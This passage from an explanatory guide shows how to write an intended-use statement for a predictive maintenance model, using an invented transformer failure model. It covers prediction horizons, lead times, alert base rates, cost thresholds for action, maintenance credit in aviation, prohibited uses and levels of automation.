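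The utility could get more warning by lengthening the horizon or running the model more often. A perfect model with a horizon of H days and an update every U days first flags each failure between H − U and H days ahead. To give at least 21 days' warning of every failure, H − U must be at least 21. Updating every 30 days therefore requires a horizon of at least 51 days, while the existing 30-day horizon would be enough with weekly updates, since the shortest warning would be 23 days. But weekly runs help only if there are new data each week, because running the model again on the same oil sample adds little.

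Developers can also build a minimum lead time into the training data. *Two Birds with One Network* (2018) sets aside a "filter window" just before each failure, when a warning would come too late, and labels only the records in an earlier "evidence window" as signs of failure. With a 51-day horizon and a 21-day filter window, the evidence window is 30 days long, so a model that runs every 30 days has one chance to flag each failure in time. The evidence window should be long enough to leave room to schedule maintenance, but not so long that healthy equipment is labeled as failing.

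Applying a minimum lead time when training a model on power transformers may cause it to give a low score to a unit that is ten days from failure. Ten days is too short for a planned outage, but an operator could still reduce the load or switch the unit off. It is therefore safer to keep flagging such units and to apply the minimum lead time only when testing the model.

### When a fault becomes detectable

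No model can give 51 days' warning of a fault that leaves no trace until 40 days before failure. Maintenance engineers call the time between the point where a developing fault becomes detectable (P) and the failure itself (F) the P–F interval. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Guide to Developing and Sustaining Preventive Maintenance Programmes* (2009), written for military aircraft, gives the rule for checks that look for such faults:

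P–F interval − time between checks ≥ time needed to act

The same condition applies with the P–F interval in place of the horizon. In the worst case, a fault becomes detectable just after a check, and nobody can find it until the next one. If a transformer fault shows up in the records 60 days before failure and the utility needs 21 days to act, the checks can be at most 39 days apart, so a monthly list is frequent enough. With a P–F interval of 40 days, the limit is 19 days, and a monthly list is not frequent enough.

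P–F intervals vary between units. Under the guide, engineers should use the shortest likely interval, since an average would leave about half the failures with less time than planned. If a failure could affect safety or the environment, the checks must also be less than half that interval apart, which ensures at least two checks between P and F. A fault missed at the first check may then be found at the second. For the 60-day fault, the limit becomes 30 days, so a monthly list exceeds it in any month with 31 days.

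The P–F interval also depends on how people check for faults. According to the guide, specialist techniques such as thermography (heat imaging) can detect a fault earlier, which extends the interval. Better sensors may therefore lengthen the lead time more than a better model would. The guide doesn't count warning lights and alarms as checks of this kind, because they indicate that the failure has already happened.

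### Horizons in other systems

Whether a prediction horizon is long or short depends on the action it has to support. Air traffic control has one of the shortest horizons. In a go-around, a pilot breaks off a landing and climbs away, which happens on about 3 in every 1,000 approaches in Europe. Controllers normally react once it has started, but by then they may already have cleared another aircraft for take-off, and the two routes may conflict. *Guidelines on Decision Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* (Beller, Humm and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that estimates the likelihood of a go-around in real time, so that controllers can plan for it.

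One set of their results is for predictions made at 2 nautical miles, a distance that an aircraft flying at 140 knots covers in about 50 seconds. A prediction this late could still be useful, because a controller needs only seconds to keep a departing aircraft on the ground. Predicting a few minutes earlier would leave more time to coordinate with colleagues, but the model would have less information about how the approach is going.

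Electricity forecasts range from minutes to days ahead. The UniWind model from the previous section forecasts wind farm output for the next day, which suits decisions about which power stations to run. Solar forecasts cover a similar range, and the shortest ones follow individual clouds. For equipment, the minimum horizon is usually the time needed to arrange a repair. Repairing a large wind turbine takes specialist crews, lifting equipment and spare parts, and bigger turbines may need more warning. Replacing a water main involves design, permits and digging up a road, so a model that ranks pipes for replacement generally needs to predict a year or more ahead. A highly accurate warning that a pipe will burst tomorrow would help a repair crew, but it would come too late to plan a replacement.

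### Measures for predicted failure dates

Some models predict how many days of life a unit has left instead of flagging a problem. Engineers call this prognostics, and the predicted quantity is the remaining useful life. *Metrics for Offline Evaluation of Prognostic Performance*, by Saxena, Celaya and colleagues, proposed measures that account for a prediction's timing as well as its accuracy. *Prognostics Performance Evaluation*, a NASA poster by the same researchers, explains that timing matters because a very accurate late prediction may be less useful than a rough early one.

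The following example is invented. A transformer fails on day 200 of monitoring, and the model makes its first prediction on day 100.

| Day | True days left | Predicted days left | Error | Within 10 days? | Within 20% of true days left? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 130 | +30 | No | No |
| 125 | 75 | 93 | +18 | No | No |
| 150 | 50 | 58 | +8 | Yes | Yes |
| 175 | 25 | 32 | +7 | Yes | No |

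The prognostic horizon is the time between the first sufficiently accurate prediction and the failure:

Prognostic horizon = day of failure − first day on which the prediction falls within the allowed error

The allowed error is a fraction α (alpha) of the time of failure. If α is 5%, the allowed error is 10 days, since the unit failed on day 200. The model first meets this on day 150, so its prognostic horizon is 50 days, more than the 21 days needed for the repair. The prognostic horizon describes past performance, whereas the prediction horizon in an intended-use statement is set in advance. A lucky early prediction can make the prognostic horizon misleadingly long, because the horizon is counted from that prediction even if the next one is far off. If the model gives a range of probable dates, the tester can require that a minimum share of the probability, called β (beta), lies within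 the allowed error.

Alpha-lambda accuracy is stricter. The tester chooses a point λ (lambda) of the way from the first prediction to the failure, and checks whether the prediction at that point is within a fraction α of the true remaining life:

Test day = day of first prediction + λ × (day of failure − day of first prediction)

(1 − α) × true days left ≤ predicted days left ≤ (1 + α) × true days left

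With λ at 0.5 and α at 20%, the test day is day 150 and the prediction must lie between 40 and 60 days, so 58 passes. With λ at 0.75, the test day is day 175 and the prediction must lie between 20 and 30 days, so 32 fails, although its error is a day smaller. The stricter limit makes sense in practice. On day 175, the 21-day arrangements must start within 4 days, but a planner who believes the prediction would think there were 11 and might reasonably wait a week.

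A third measure, relative accuracy, gives a number instead of a pass or fail. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the error to the true remaining life, and it falls from 0.84 on day 150 to 0.72 on day 175. *Physics-Informed Condition Monitoring of SiC Power Modules* (2026) uses relative accuracy and a variant of alpha-lambda accuracy, which is the share of all predictions that fall within the narrowing 20% limits. In the table, that share would be one in four.

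Saxena and colleagues designed these measures for cases where equipment has run until it failed and the failure date is known. A utility has few such records, partly because when a crew repairs a flagged transformer, nobody learns when it would have failed. The monthly list also contains no predicted dates, so the closest equivalent for that model is the share of all failures that it first flags at least 21 days ahead.

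### Accuracy at different distances from failure

Predictions usually get better as failure approaches, because the signs of damage become stronger. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning Framework for Remaining Useful Life Prediction in Turbofan Engines* (2025) breaks down a model's errors, measured in operating cycles, from its best run on a standard set of simulated jet engines.

| True remaining life | Root-mean-square error | Mean absolute error |
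|---|---|---|
| 30 cycles or fewer | 5.14 | 4.30 |
| 30–80 cycles | 12.87 | 9.64 |
| More than 80 cycles | 18.95 | 14.23 |
| All engines | 16.22 | 12.04 |

The root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large errors, is nearly four times as high in the earliest range as in the last, so the overall figure of 16.22 describes neither well. The paper argues that errors of 15–20 cycles hardly matter to maintenance schedules while more than 80 cycles remain. That is true if a repair takes a few cycles to arrange, but a planner who needs a part that takes 90 cycles to arrive has to order it in the range where the model is least accurate. The model is much more accurate in the last 30 cycles, but by then it is too late to order the part.

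The improvement is also less clear in relative terms. If the engines in each range are spread evenly, the average remaining life is 15 cycles in the last range and 55 in the middle one, so the mean absolute error is about 29% of the average remaining life in the last range and 18% in the middle one. A model can therefore become more accurate in cycles as failure approaches and still do worse on alpha-lambda accuracy. A supplier should report error both in cycles and as a percentage of remaining life, at the distance from failure where the utility has to decide.

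In a more realistic setting, *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) tested Falcon, a system that predicts failures of graphics processors in industrial computing clusters up to 48 hours ahead. Its median lead times for detected failures ranged from 17.34 to 35.57 hours. Falcon detected only 42.3% of one type of failure, however, so most failures of that type came with no usable warning. Half of the detected failures also had less warning than the median, which makes the median a poor choice for a minimum lead time.

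A competing method gave earlier warnings of the same type of failure, but only 18.2% of its alerts were correct. The trade-off between early warnings and false alarms should be considered alongside the decisions that the output supports. The warning time a supplier quotes is of little use without the false-alarm rate at the same alert threshold.

Falcon also raises an alert only after repeated signs of trouble. Without this rule, it would detect 69.2% of that type of failure instead of 42.3%, but it would raise more false alarms. Such a rule adds little delay in a system that receives new readings continually. But if the transformer model had to flag a unit on two monthly lists in a row, the second flag would come after the first one's 30 days had run out.

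### A quiet month is no evidence about month six

A missing flag on the January list means only that the model predicts no failure in January. If a perfect 30-day model flags no transformers on that list, the utility can expect no failures in January. At 4 failures a year, it should still expect about 1.7 failures between February and June, all among transformers that had no flag in January.

The Ministry of Defence guide defines the conditional probability of failure as the probability that an item fails during an interval, given that it survives to enter it. The January score concerns this probability for January. The probability for June is a separate quantity, and the two may differ greatly in a transformer whose insulation is decaying. Suppose its probabilities for six successive months are 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 3%. The chance that it fails at some point in the half-year is 1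 minus the product of the six monthly chances of survival:

1 − (0.999 × 0.998 × 0.995 × 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.97) ≈ 6.6%

A planner who multiplied the January figure by six would get 0.6%, eleven times too low.

The January data often cannot show a failure that is six months away. If a fault becomes detectable 90 days before failure, one that causes a failure in the sixth month leaves no trace for at least the first 60 days, so even a better model could not detect it in January. Six consecutive lists without a warning do cover six months, but only once all six have arrived. A utility that wants to postpone a check by half a year needs a model tested at that horizon.

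### The horizon clause

The following clause replaces the one-line draft for the invented model. It keeps the 30-day horizon, because the supplier has tested no other.

> **Prediction horizon.** A flag means the transformer is likely to fail within 30 days of the data date printed on the list. The model runs once a month.

> **Minimum lead time.** A planned repair outage requires 21 days after planners receive the first flag. In tests and annual reviews of the model's use for such outages, any failure with less warning counts as missed. Planners must not assume that a flag gives them 21 days before failure. If the prediction horizon is lengthened or the list is issued more often, the supplier must run new tests, with results for the time before failure when planners have to decide.

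> **Period of validity.** Each list expires 30 days after its data date or when the next list arrives, whichever is sooner. A transformer's result expires immediately if the transformer trips, is repaired or leaves the operating envelope. An expired result counts as "no prediction". The absence of a flag is not evidence about any day after the list expires.

The supplier can count the transformer that failed on 12 March as a correct prediction because it was on the March list, but it counts as missed in the utility's review of planned outages because the planners had only 9 days to arrange an outage.

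## Which decisions it supports and which actions it prohibits

A maintenance planner who receives a valid flag in early March knows which transformer it concerns and how long the flag remains valid. The decision boundary, not the alert threshold, determines whether the flag justifies sending an inspector, switching the transformer off, or neither.

At the hypothetical utility, the alert threshold is a score of 0.70 and determines which transformers appear on the monthly list, while the decision boundary determines what people may do with the list. The utility can change one without changing the other. If it lowered the threshold to 0.60, more transformers would appear on the list, but planners could still only order inspections. If it let planners cancel inspections of unflagged transformers, the list would stay the same, but the risk to the network could be quite different. A sensible threshold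 depends on what people will do about an alert, so the utility should decide what the list may be used for before the supplier sets the threshold.

### What a decision clause contains

A typical first draft reads, "Planners may use the flags to support maintenance decisions." Nobody could break this rule, because ordering an inspection and cancelling one are both maintenance decisions. A usable clause has five parts: the decision, the person who takes it, the other evidence that person needs, the alert threshold and the permitted responses. This invented version contains all five:

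> If a transformer's score is 0.70 or higher, the maintenance planner decides within two working days whether to inspect it ahead of schedule. The planner needs no other evidence. The planner may order an inspection or an early oil test, or decline and record the reason.

The intended-use statement should assign each decision to a role with the authority and training to make it. Decisions that use the same data may need different people. The FAA's *Operational Authorization of Integrated Aircraft Health Management Systems* (2022) is guidance from the US aviation regulator for operators that monitor their aircraft with sensors. Under this guidance, anyone who uses the data to determine that an aircraft is fit to fly needs a personal certificate, such as a mechanic's. Staff who use the same data to adjust the maintenance schedule need training but may not need a certificate.

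Other evidence can confirm a flag only if the model did not already use it. For example, a planner who looks up the oil sample that the model used has no new evidence for the flag.

The threshold may also differ between decisions. In an example from the FAA, the manufacturer of a landing-gear brake sets the alert level at 2% wear remaining, but an operator removes the brake at 5% to avoid a more expensive repair. The earlier alert does not necessarily indicate a fault. Staff should know which kind of alert they have received, or they may start to treat the manufacturer's limit as negotiable too.

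The permitted responses should include declining a recommendation, because a planner who may only accept is not making a decision. The recorded reasons for declining are also useful when the utility reviews the model.

### How many alerts are real

Suppose the model scores all 400 transformers every month, or 4,800 unit-months a year (one unit-month is one transformer for one month). Four of these end in a failure. The model flags 80% of the failures and wrongly flags 1% of the 4,796 healthy unit-months.

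| | Flag | No flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer fails within the month | 3.2 | 0.8 | 4 |
| Transformer does not fail | 48.0 | 4,748.0 | 4,796 |
| Total | 51.2 | 4,748.8 | 4,800 |

The planners receive about 51 alerts a year, of which 3.2 are real. The probability that a flagged transformer is about to fail is therefore 3.2 / 51.2, or 6.25% (one in 16). This is much lower than the 99% many people would expect from a model with a 1% false-alarm rate, because failures are rare and the 1% applies to a very large number of healthy transformers. The flag is still informative, because it raises the probability of failure 75-fold from the fleet average of 0.083% a month.

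If the model caught all four yearly failures, the probability that an alert is real would rise only to 7.7%, whereas halving the false alerts would raise it to 11.8%. Narrowing the asset scope to cover only two of the four failures would lower it to 3.2%, because the model would give 1.6 real alerts a year and the same 48 false ones.

The calculation also assumes that each alert is independent, but a healthy transformer with unusual gas levels may trigger one every month, so the 48 false alarms could come from four transformers. A planner who has already inspected such a unit twice has good reason to decline a third inspection.

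### When an alert justifies an action

Whether 6.25% is high enough depends on the action. Let p be the probability that the transformer fails, L the loss if it does, C the cost of acting, and e the share of the loss that acting averts. If nobody acts, the expected loss is pL. If somebody acts, the utility pays C for certain and still expects to lose p(1 − e)L. Acting is cheaper if

C + p(1 − e)L < pL

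which simplifies to C < peL, or

p > C / (eL)

In the invented utility, a failure costs $4 million and an inspection costs $20,000. An inspection finds the fault in half of the transformers that are about to fail, and in 60% of those cases there is still time to prevent the loss, so e is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Immediate removal from service costs $400,000, mostly for rerouting the load and bringing in a spare, and prevents the whole loss.

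| | Inspection | Immediate removal |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of acting (C) | $20,000 | $400,000 |
| Share of loss averted (e) | 0.3 | 1 |
| Probability needed, C / (eL) | 1.7% | 10% |
| Expected loss averted at 6.25% | $75,000 | $250,000 |
| Net result per alert | +$55,000 | −$150,000 |

The same alert supports inspection but not removal. Over a year, inspecting all 51 flagged transformers would cost about $1.0 million and avert $3.8 million of losses. Removing them all would cost $20.5 million and avert $12.8 million of losses.

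Inspection is still justified if these figures are fairly far off. It is justified at the 3.2% that a narrow scope gives, and at 6.25% it is justified as long as it averts more than 8% of the loss. It is not justified if the false-alarm rate is 5%, because p then drops to 1.3%. EASA's *CS-29 Amendment 12* (2024), European guidance on monitoring helicopters by their vibration, requires a false-alarm rate that does not impair the aircraft's operation or maintenance. The same kind of requirement makes sense for a utility, which can use its own costs to express it as a number.

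The case against removal is easier to overturn. If a failure cost more than $6.4 million, a 6.25% chance of it would justify removal on cost alone, and the failure of a transformer that supplies a hospital may well cost more than that. The utility should therefore calculate the failure cost separately for its most critical units. It should not put a price on danger to people and add it to L. It should use the ordinary safety rules to decide whether crews may work next to a transformer that may explode.

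An inspection can supply the evidence that removal needs. Suppose it also finds signs of a fault in 5% of healthy transformers. Among flagged transformers, the probability of failure after a positive finding is

(0.0625 × 0.5) / (0.0625 × 0.5 + 0.9375 × 0.05) = 40%

This is well above the 10% threshold for removal. Even if removal comes in time for only 60% of these failures, the threshold is still just 16.7%. After a negative finding, the probability is 3.4%, about 40 times the fleet average, so follow-up should continue.

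A stricter alert threshold could also support removal. Suppose that at a score of 0.90 the model catches half of the failures but flags only 0.2% of healthy unit-months. About 17% of these alerts would be real. But requiring an inspection is safer, because that estimate would rest on two detected failures a year, and it would take many years to show that the true figure was at least 10%.

### Adding a check and removing one

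Inspections prompted by a flag add to those the utility already schedules. A manager might also want to use the list to cancel scheduled inspections of unflagged transformers. The rule appears to support this, because an unflagged transformer has a 0.017% chance of failing that month (0.8 / 4,748.8), a hundredth of the 1.7% at which an inspection becomes worthwhile.

The calculation makes an invalid comparison because the 0.017% covers only one month and the failure types in the model's scope, while a scheduled inspection protects the transformer until the next inspection and includes the bushings and tap changer. The inspections also supply the model's data. If planners cancelled oil tests because the model had raised no flag, every transformer would fall outside the model's operating envelope within six months because it would have no recent sample.

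The four yearly failures exclude those that inspections already prevent. Suppose inspections prevent another two a year. If the utility cancelled inspections for all unflagged units, the model would flag 80% of these two, and the resulting inspections would avert 30% of the loss from those it flagged. The remaining loss would equal about 1.5 failures, or $6 million a year, while a utility that inspects half its fleet each year would save at most $4 million. If inspections prevent only one failure a year, the saving would exceed the loss. The model's test results do not show how many failures inspections prevent, so they are not enough to determine whether cancelling inspections would save money. EASA similarly warns that failure data from parts that crews replace at fixed intervals may be too optimistic if a monitoring system then allows longer intervals.

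The evidence for removing a check also takes longer to collect than the evidence for adding one. The main risk of adding checks is wasted inspections, which the utility can measure quickly. One year of use gives 4,796 healthy unit-months, and 48 false alarms among them would put the true false-alarm rate between about 0.7% and 1.3%, if the alarms are independent. Removing checks relies on the detection rate, which is much harder to estimate. After five years and 20 failures, a model that had caught 16 could have a true detection rate between 56% and 94%.

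A missed failure can do more harm if planners use the model's flags to cancel inspections as well as to add them, because a cancelled inspection might have caught it. If planners only add inspections, a missed failure leaves the utility roughly where it was before it had a model, as long as staff do not become less careful because of the list.

### Credit in helicopter monitoring

Aviation regulators have dealt with this difference for decades under the term "credit". Helicopters serving offshore platforms in the UK and Norway began to carry health and usage monitoring systems (HUMS) in the early 1990s. According to *Helicopter HUMS Maintenance Credit*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, the term comes from the phrase "no hazard no credit". Regulators accepted that the early installations did not endanger the aircraft, but did not approve their monitoring function.

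The US guidance is chapter MG 15 of the FAA's *Certification of Transport Category Rotorcraft*, or AC 29-2C, which describes one acceptable way to comply with the regulations. As summarised by Meissner, Wicke and Wende in *Certifiable Condition-Based Maintenance in Civil Aviation*, a use is for credit if it adds to, replaces or intervenes in maintenance practices or flight operations. This definition is wider than the one in the transformer statement, where credit means permission to drop, delay or replace an existing check. But the FAA requires no authorisation for tasks that operators set themselves and that have no influence on airworthiness, so in practice operators can make many additions without it.

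An applicant for credit under MG 15 must determine how serious the consequences would be if the monitoring failed. The whole chain from sensor to screen must then meet a corresponding standard. This is demanding because the last links are often ordinary office computers. *Flight-Critical Data Integrity Assurance for Ground-Based COTS Components* (Lee and Krodel, 2006) examines helicopter systems whose ground stations could be PCs running Windows, possibly with an internet connection. It lists installation, validation of the credit and continued airworthiness as the three subjects the guidance covers. For the transformer model, the chain would include the oil sensors, the historian and the software that prints the list.

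EASA, which no longer recognises MG 15 for certifying vibration monitoring, draws the clearest line between adding information and removing checks. It allows manufacturers to install a system for supplementary information on a "no hazard/no credit" basis. The documents for operators must then state the approved purposes and ensure that the system does not replace, even partly, any maintenance task on which airworthiness depends. They must also say that the installation has no safety benefit. A commenter in EASA's public consultation objected that this "promotes a falsity", since the extra data can prompt maintenance before a catastrophic failure. The objection seems factually right. A utility can avoid the problem by stating instead that nobody may use the model's benefit to justify reducing other checks, which holds even if the benefit is large.

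EASA wants an applicant for credit to list the parts, their failure modes and the severity of each, the signs of damage that the system will detect, and the kind of credit. Where possible, the applicant also states the extent of the credit, such as an increase in an inspection interval from 10 to 100 flight hours. The applicant must provide direct evidence, such as service experience on the same or a similar type, or tests in which a fault develops naturally or from a deliberate defect. Systems with no airworthiness function can get approval with little or no such data. EASA demands less of a credit system if an independent check remains that has at least one chance to find the fault in time. A utility could likewise space its oil tests further apart before it considers abolishing any.

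Meissner and colleagues say that a monitoring system that replaces an existing task should detect faults at least as well as the task did. This standard is hard to apply because utilities often don't know how well their inspections detect faults. Meissner and colleagues also found that guidelines for minimum diagnostic performance were still lacking.

There are still good reasons to want credit, because scheduled checks can be excessive and some cause damage. In the 2025 review *Guidance for the Certification and Continued Airworthiness of IVHM Functions for Aviation*, Rajamani repeats a comparison from the 1970s. A major structural inspection of the DC-8 airliner took 4 million hours of work, while a similar inspection of the much larger Boeing 747, which benefited from a more systematic maintenance programme, took 66,000. Aerossurance mentions that taking a helicopter apart for inspection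 risks maintenance error. It also cites Airbus Helicopters data suggesting that some parts are retired after a half or a third of the life they would have on typical flights.

A permanent ban on removing checks would therefore be too strict. But adding inspections and cancelling them need separate approvals, because permission to add them is not evidence that cancelling them is safe. Rajamani explains that most monitoring functions entered aviation because they saved money and had no effect on safety, so regulators had little reason to examine them. People may later mistake a long record of such use for evidence that an inspection can safely be dropped.

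### Five kinds of prohibited action

An intended-use statement should prohibit the misuses people will be tempted to commit. The following lines for the transformer model and the misuses are invented.

| Kind | Prohibition | Misuse it anticipates |
|---|---|---|
| Changing equipment | No software may use a score to change load, voltage, cooling or the position of a breaker. | An engineer connects the scores to the load-management software to save the operators work. |
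| Overriding protection | Nobody may switch a tripped transformer back on, or block or adjust a relay, because of a score or a missing flag. | A relay trips at night, and the operator assumes a false trip because the transformer had no flag. |
| Deferring required maintenance | Nobody may cancel, postpone or shorten a scheduled check because of a score or a missing flag. | A planner with too few crews skips the transformers without a flag. |
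| Acting on the output alone | Nobody may remove a transformer from service because of a flag without a new finding that supports it. | After an expensive failure, a manager orders every flagged transformer off. |
| Use outside scope | Nobody may use a score for excluded equipment or failure types, after the list expires, or to rank transformers for replacement. | The finance department sorts the January scores to plan ten years of spending. |

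None of these people intends harm, and most are trying to save time or money. A good way to find such misuses is to show the list to planners, operators and accountants before the utility starts using it, and ask what they would like to do with it. A prohibition on something nobody would want to do probably lengthens the page without improving safety.

The words "because of" in the first four rows, or the equivalent phrase about software that uses a score, limit the prohibition to actions taken on the basis of the model's output. An operator who sees smoke from a flagged transformer must be free to switch it off at once, without waiting for an inspection. The relay example has a more specific basis than general distrust of models. The absence of a flag is evidence about an ordinary month, and a relay trip is strong evidence that the month is no longer ordinary. The trip may also come from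 lightning or a short circuit, which the model does not cover.

Scheduled inspections can be deferred without anyone deciding to defer them. If the utility has crews for 200 inspections a year and flags add 51, some scheduled inspections will slip unless it hires more people. The clause should therefore require every scheduled inspection to take place by its due date, even when crews inspect a flagged transformer first. An airline with full FAA authorisation still may not substitute monitoring for a designated group of required inspections.

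The fourth prohibition should apply only to actions that a flag alone is too weak to justify. Some suppliers write it as "never act on the output alone", which would be a mistake for this model because the calculation shows that a flag alone is enough to justify an inspection. Planners would have to find a second reason for each inspection, and would either miss real failures or invent reasons.

Technical barriers can enforce some of these prohibitions, most easily the one on changing equipment, but no barrier can prevent a planner from giving unflagged transformers less attention. Exclusions may also have legal effects, but for everyday use the test is whether a planner can tell if a particular case is permitted or prohibited.

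### How precise vendors' limits are

Microsoft's *Responsible Use of AI* covers a service that detects anomalies in sensor data, with factories, oil rigs and pipelines among its suggested uses. Where people could be hurt, Microsoft tells customers to "include human review of outputs prior to any decision regarding operations". It also rules out using the service for decisions "that may have serious adverse impacts", such as those based on heartbeat or blood glucose monitoring. A pipeline operator would have trouble applying both rules, because pipelines are a suggested use but a missed leak could have very serious impacts. For the review, Microsoft highly recommends involving subject-matter experts in monitoring alerts, and suggests that people check the results, the variables that contributed most and any correlated variables.

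Microsoft limits automation more precisely, stating that raw output should not feed an automated decision process without human oversight or post-processing. An engineer can check this by tracing the data connections, but "post-processing" is broad enough that a few lines of code to round the score might qualify.

The limits on data are the most precise. At most about 1% of the training data should be abnormal, under 20% of values should be missing, and each variable should have at least 15,000 data points. A utility can use these figures to reject an unsuitable use in a few minutes. Hourly load readings would take 625 days to reach 15,000 points, so a utility would have to wait almost 21 months to train a model on a new transformer's own data. Monthly oil samples would take 1,250 years. Microsoft presents the 15,000-point minimum as a rule of thumb and encourages customers with less data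 to experiment.

Nozomi Networks offers "analytical insights and recommendations only", a phrase that includes no number or decision to check. A manual from GPMS, which makes helicopter monitoring systems, is more useful because it states that the maintenance programme approved by the aviation authority determines whether the aircraft is airworthy. That statement has no numbers either, but it makes clear that the programme takes precedence when the monitor disagrees with it.

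The terms from Nozomi Networks would let a planner skip an oil test because nothing was flagged. Microsoft's guidance probably would too, unless the planner considers a transformer failure a serious adverse impact. Under a rule like the one from GPMS, the test goes ahead unless the approved programme itself allows the change. A customer who copies the vague limits has no decision boundary, though the vagueness is understandable because vendors write for thousands of customers and cannot know each one's inspection schedule.

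### Owner, version and review

An intended-use statement needs one owner who can enforce it. In the hypothetical utility, this is the asset manager, who controls the inspection schedule. The FAA lets an operator contract out its whole monitoring programme, but the operator remains responsible for it. Likewise, a utility should remain responsible for a model that its supplier runs.

The statement should name the model version it covers, because a threshold is meaningful only for the model that produces the scores. After retraining, a score of 0.70 may correspond to twice as many false alarms, so a supplier's software update could make inspections unprofitable even if the statement stayed the same. Planners should therefore receive no flags from a new version until the owner has approved a matching statement. The old version can stay in use until then.

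An expiry date keeps the statement from staying in force through neglect. If nobody renews it, the inspection schedule continues without the model's flags. One year is a reasonable period for this model because 12 lists contain enough alerts to check the false-alarm rate.

Some events should start a review sooner. The FAA wants some operators to report when the system misses a fault it was certified to detect, or reports a fault that the workshop can't confirm. The utility can review every missed failure, because it expects about one a year. It should look for the cause of each miss and not draw conclusions from the count, because even a model that really detects 80% of failures will miss two or more out of four in 18% of years.

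Unconfirmed flags need a numerical limit, because 15 out of 16 flags will be false even when the model works as tested. The utility expects about four flags a month. If flags are independent, more than ten would occur by chance in only about one month in 200, so ten is a workable limit. The FAA also requires a procedure for assessing how changes to the fleet affect an existing authorisation. For transformers, such changes include new designs, sensors and maintenance practices.

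### The complete statement

The table combines the decision and prohibition clauses with the earlier clauses on scope, envelope and horizon. All names, dates and limits are invented. Because the statement gives no credit for the tool's predictions, the inspection schedule applies to every transformer at all times, and it is the only safeguard for a transformer marked "no prediction".

| Element | Statement for the transformer failure model |
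|---|---|
| Version and owner | Statement 3.0, for model version 2.4 only. The asset manager owns and approves it. |
| Start and expiry | Starts on 1 January 2027 and expires on 31 December 2027. After expiry, flags do not count and the inspection schedule continues. |
| Purpose and users | Helps maintenance planners, asset engineers and control-room operators find transformers that need attention before their next scheduled check. |
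| Asset scope | 388 transformers, listed by serial number in the annex, up to 45 years old. Covers slow decay of insulation and overheating inside the main tank. Excludes bushings, tap changers, lightning, short circuits on connected lines, and damage by people or animals. |
| New units | Out of scope until the asset manager adds the serial number. A design already in the annex needs 12 months of the unit's own records. A new design also needs test results on whole units absent from training, with missed failures and false alarms shown separately. |
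| Operating envelope | Load 5–110% of rating; oil −10 °C to 88 °C; normal network arrangement on at least 25 of the past 30 days; monthly average outdoor temperature within the tested range for the season; load and oil-temperature readings for at least 90% of hours, none frozen for more than 24 hours; last oil sample under six months old; record passes the distance check. |
| Outside the envelope | The list shows "no prediction" and the reason. If only the outdoor temperature is missing, it shows the score marked "reduced data". An engineer reviews units that fail the distance check within one week. If more than 60 units show "no prediction" in a month, the whole fleet relies on the inspection schedule until engineers find the cause. |
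| Prediction horizon | A flag means a raised probability of failure within 30 days of the data date. The model runs monthly. |
| Lead time | A planned repair outage needs 21 days after planners receive the first flag. Planners must not assume that a flag leaves that long. Reviews of planned outages count failures with less warning as missed. Any change to the horizon or update interval requires new tests. |
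| Period of validity | Until 30 days after the data date or the next list, whichever is sooner. A transformer's result expires at once if it trips, undergoes repair or leaves the envelope. |
| Tested performance | Flags 80% of covered failures and 1% of healthy unit-months. At most about one flag in 16 precedes a failure. |
| Decision: early inspection | The maintenance planner decides within two working days of a score of 0.70 or higher. No other evidence needed. May order an inspection or early oil test, or decline and record the reason. |
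| Decision: lower load | The control-room operator decides, after a flag and an asset engineer's review of the current readings. May reduce the load, keep it as it is, or ask for an inspection first. |
| Decision: removal from service | The senior asset engineer decides, after a flag and a supporting finding from an inspection or a new oil sample. May remove the transformer at once, plan an outage, or keep it in service with further checks. |
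| Credit | None. Every scheduled check takes place in full and by its due date, with or without a flag. |
| Prohibited actions | No software may use a score to change equipment. Nobody may, because of a score or missing flag, switch a tripped transformer back on, alter a relay, or cancel, postpone or shorten a scheduled check. Nobody may remove a transformer because of a flag alone. Nobody may use scores outside the asset scope, after expiry, or to rank transformers for replacement. |
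| Other reasons to act | Emergency procedures, relay trips and safety rules apply whatever the score. |
| Events that force a review | A covered failure without a flag; more than ten flags in one month; more than 60 units without a prediction; a new model version or threshold; a new transformer design, sensor or maintenance practice; a large change in the cost of a failure; any prohibited use. |
| Records | Planners keep each list, their response to each flag and what the crew found. The asset manager keeps all earlier versions of the statement. |

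## What separates advice from control

The finished transformer statement leaves every decision to a planner, an engineer or an operator, and no software may use a score to change equipment. It can be hard to tell whether a real installation fits that description. A person may review the model's output yet have no real influence over what the breaker does. A model sold as advisory may also operate equipment through other software that its supplier has never seen.

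### Where the scales put the line

Engineers have sorted such arrangements into levels since the 1970s. The best-known scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people control remote underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. The table paraphrases the ten levels of the 2000 version, which most people now use.

| Level | Role of the computer |
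|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a limited time |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person |
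| 10 | Decides and acts without any regard to the person |

A system is advisory up to level 5 and a control system from level 6. At both levels, the person sees one proposal and can stop it. At level 5, nothing happens until the person agrees (management by consent). At level 6, the change goes ahead unless the person objects in time (management by exception).

A single scale of automation does not show which part of the work the computer does. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four stages, each with its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. The transformer model is highly automated in the first two stages and somewhat automated in the third, because the alert threshold selects which units to list. The fourth stage is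 not automated.

The line between advice and control belongs at the fourth stage, but the earlier stages affect how much the person can know. In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, a paper on nuclear plants, Bye (2026) considers using AI to supplement the operators' own analysis by filtering the many alarms during a disturbance. If a plant showed operators only the filtered list, they would still move every valve themselves, but they could not consider an alarm that the filter had removed.

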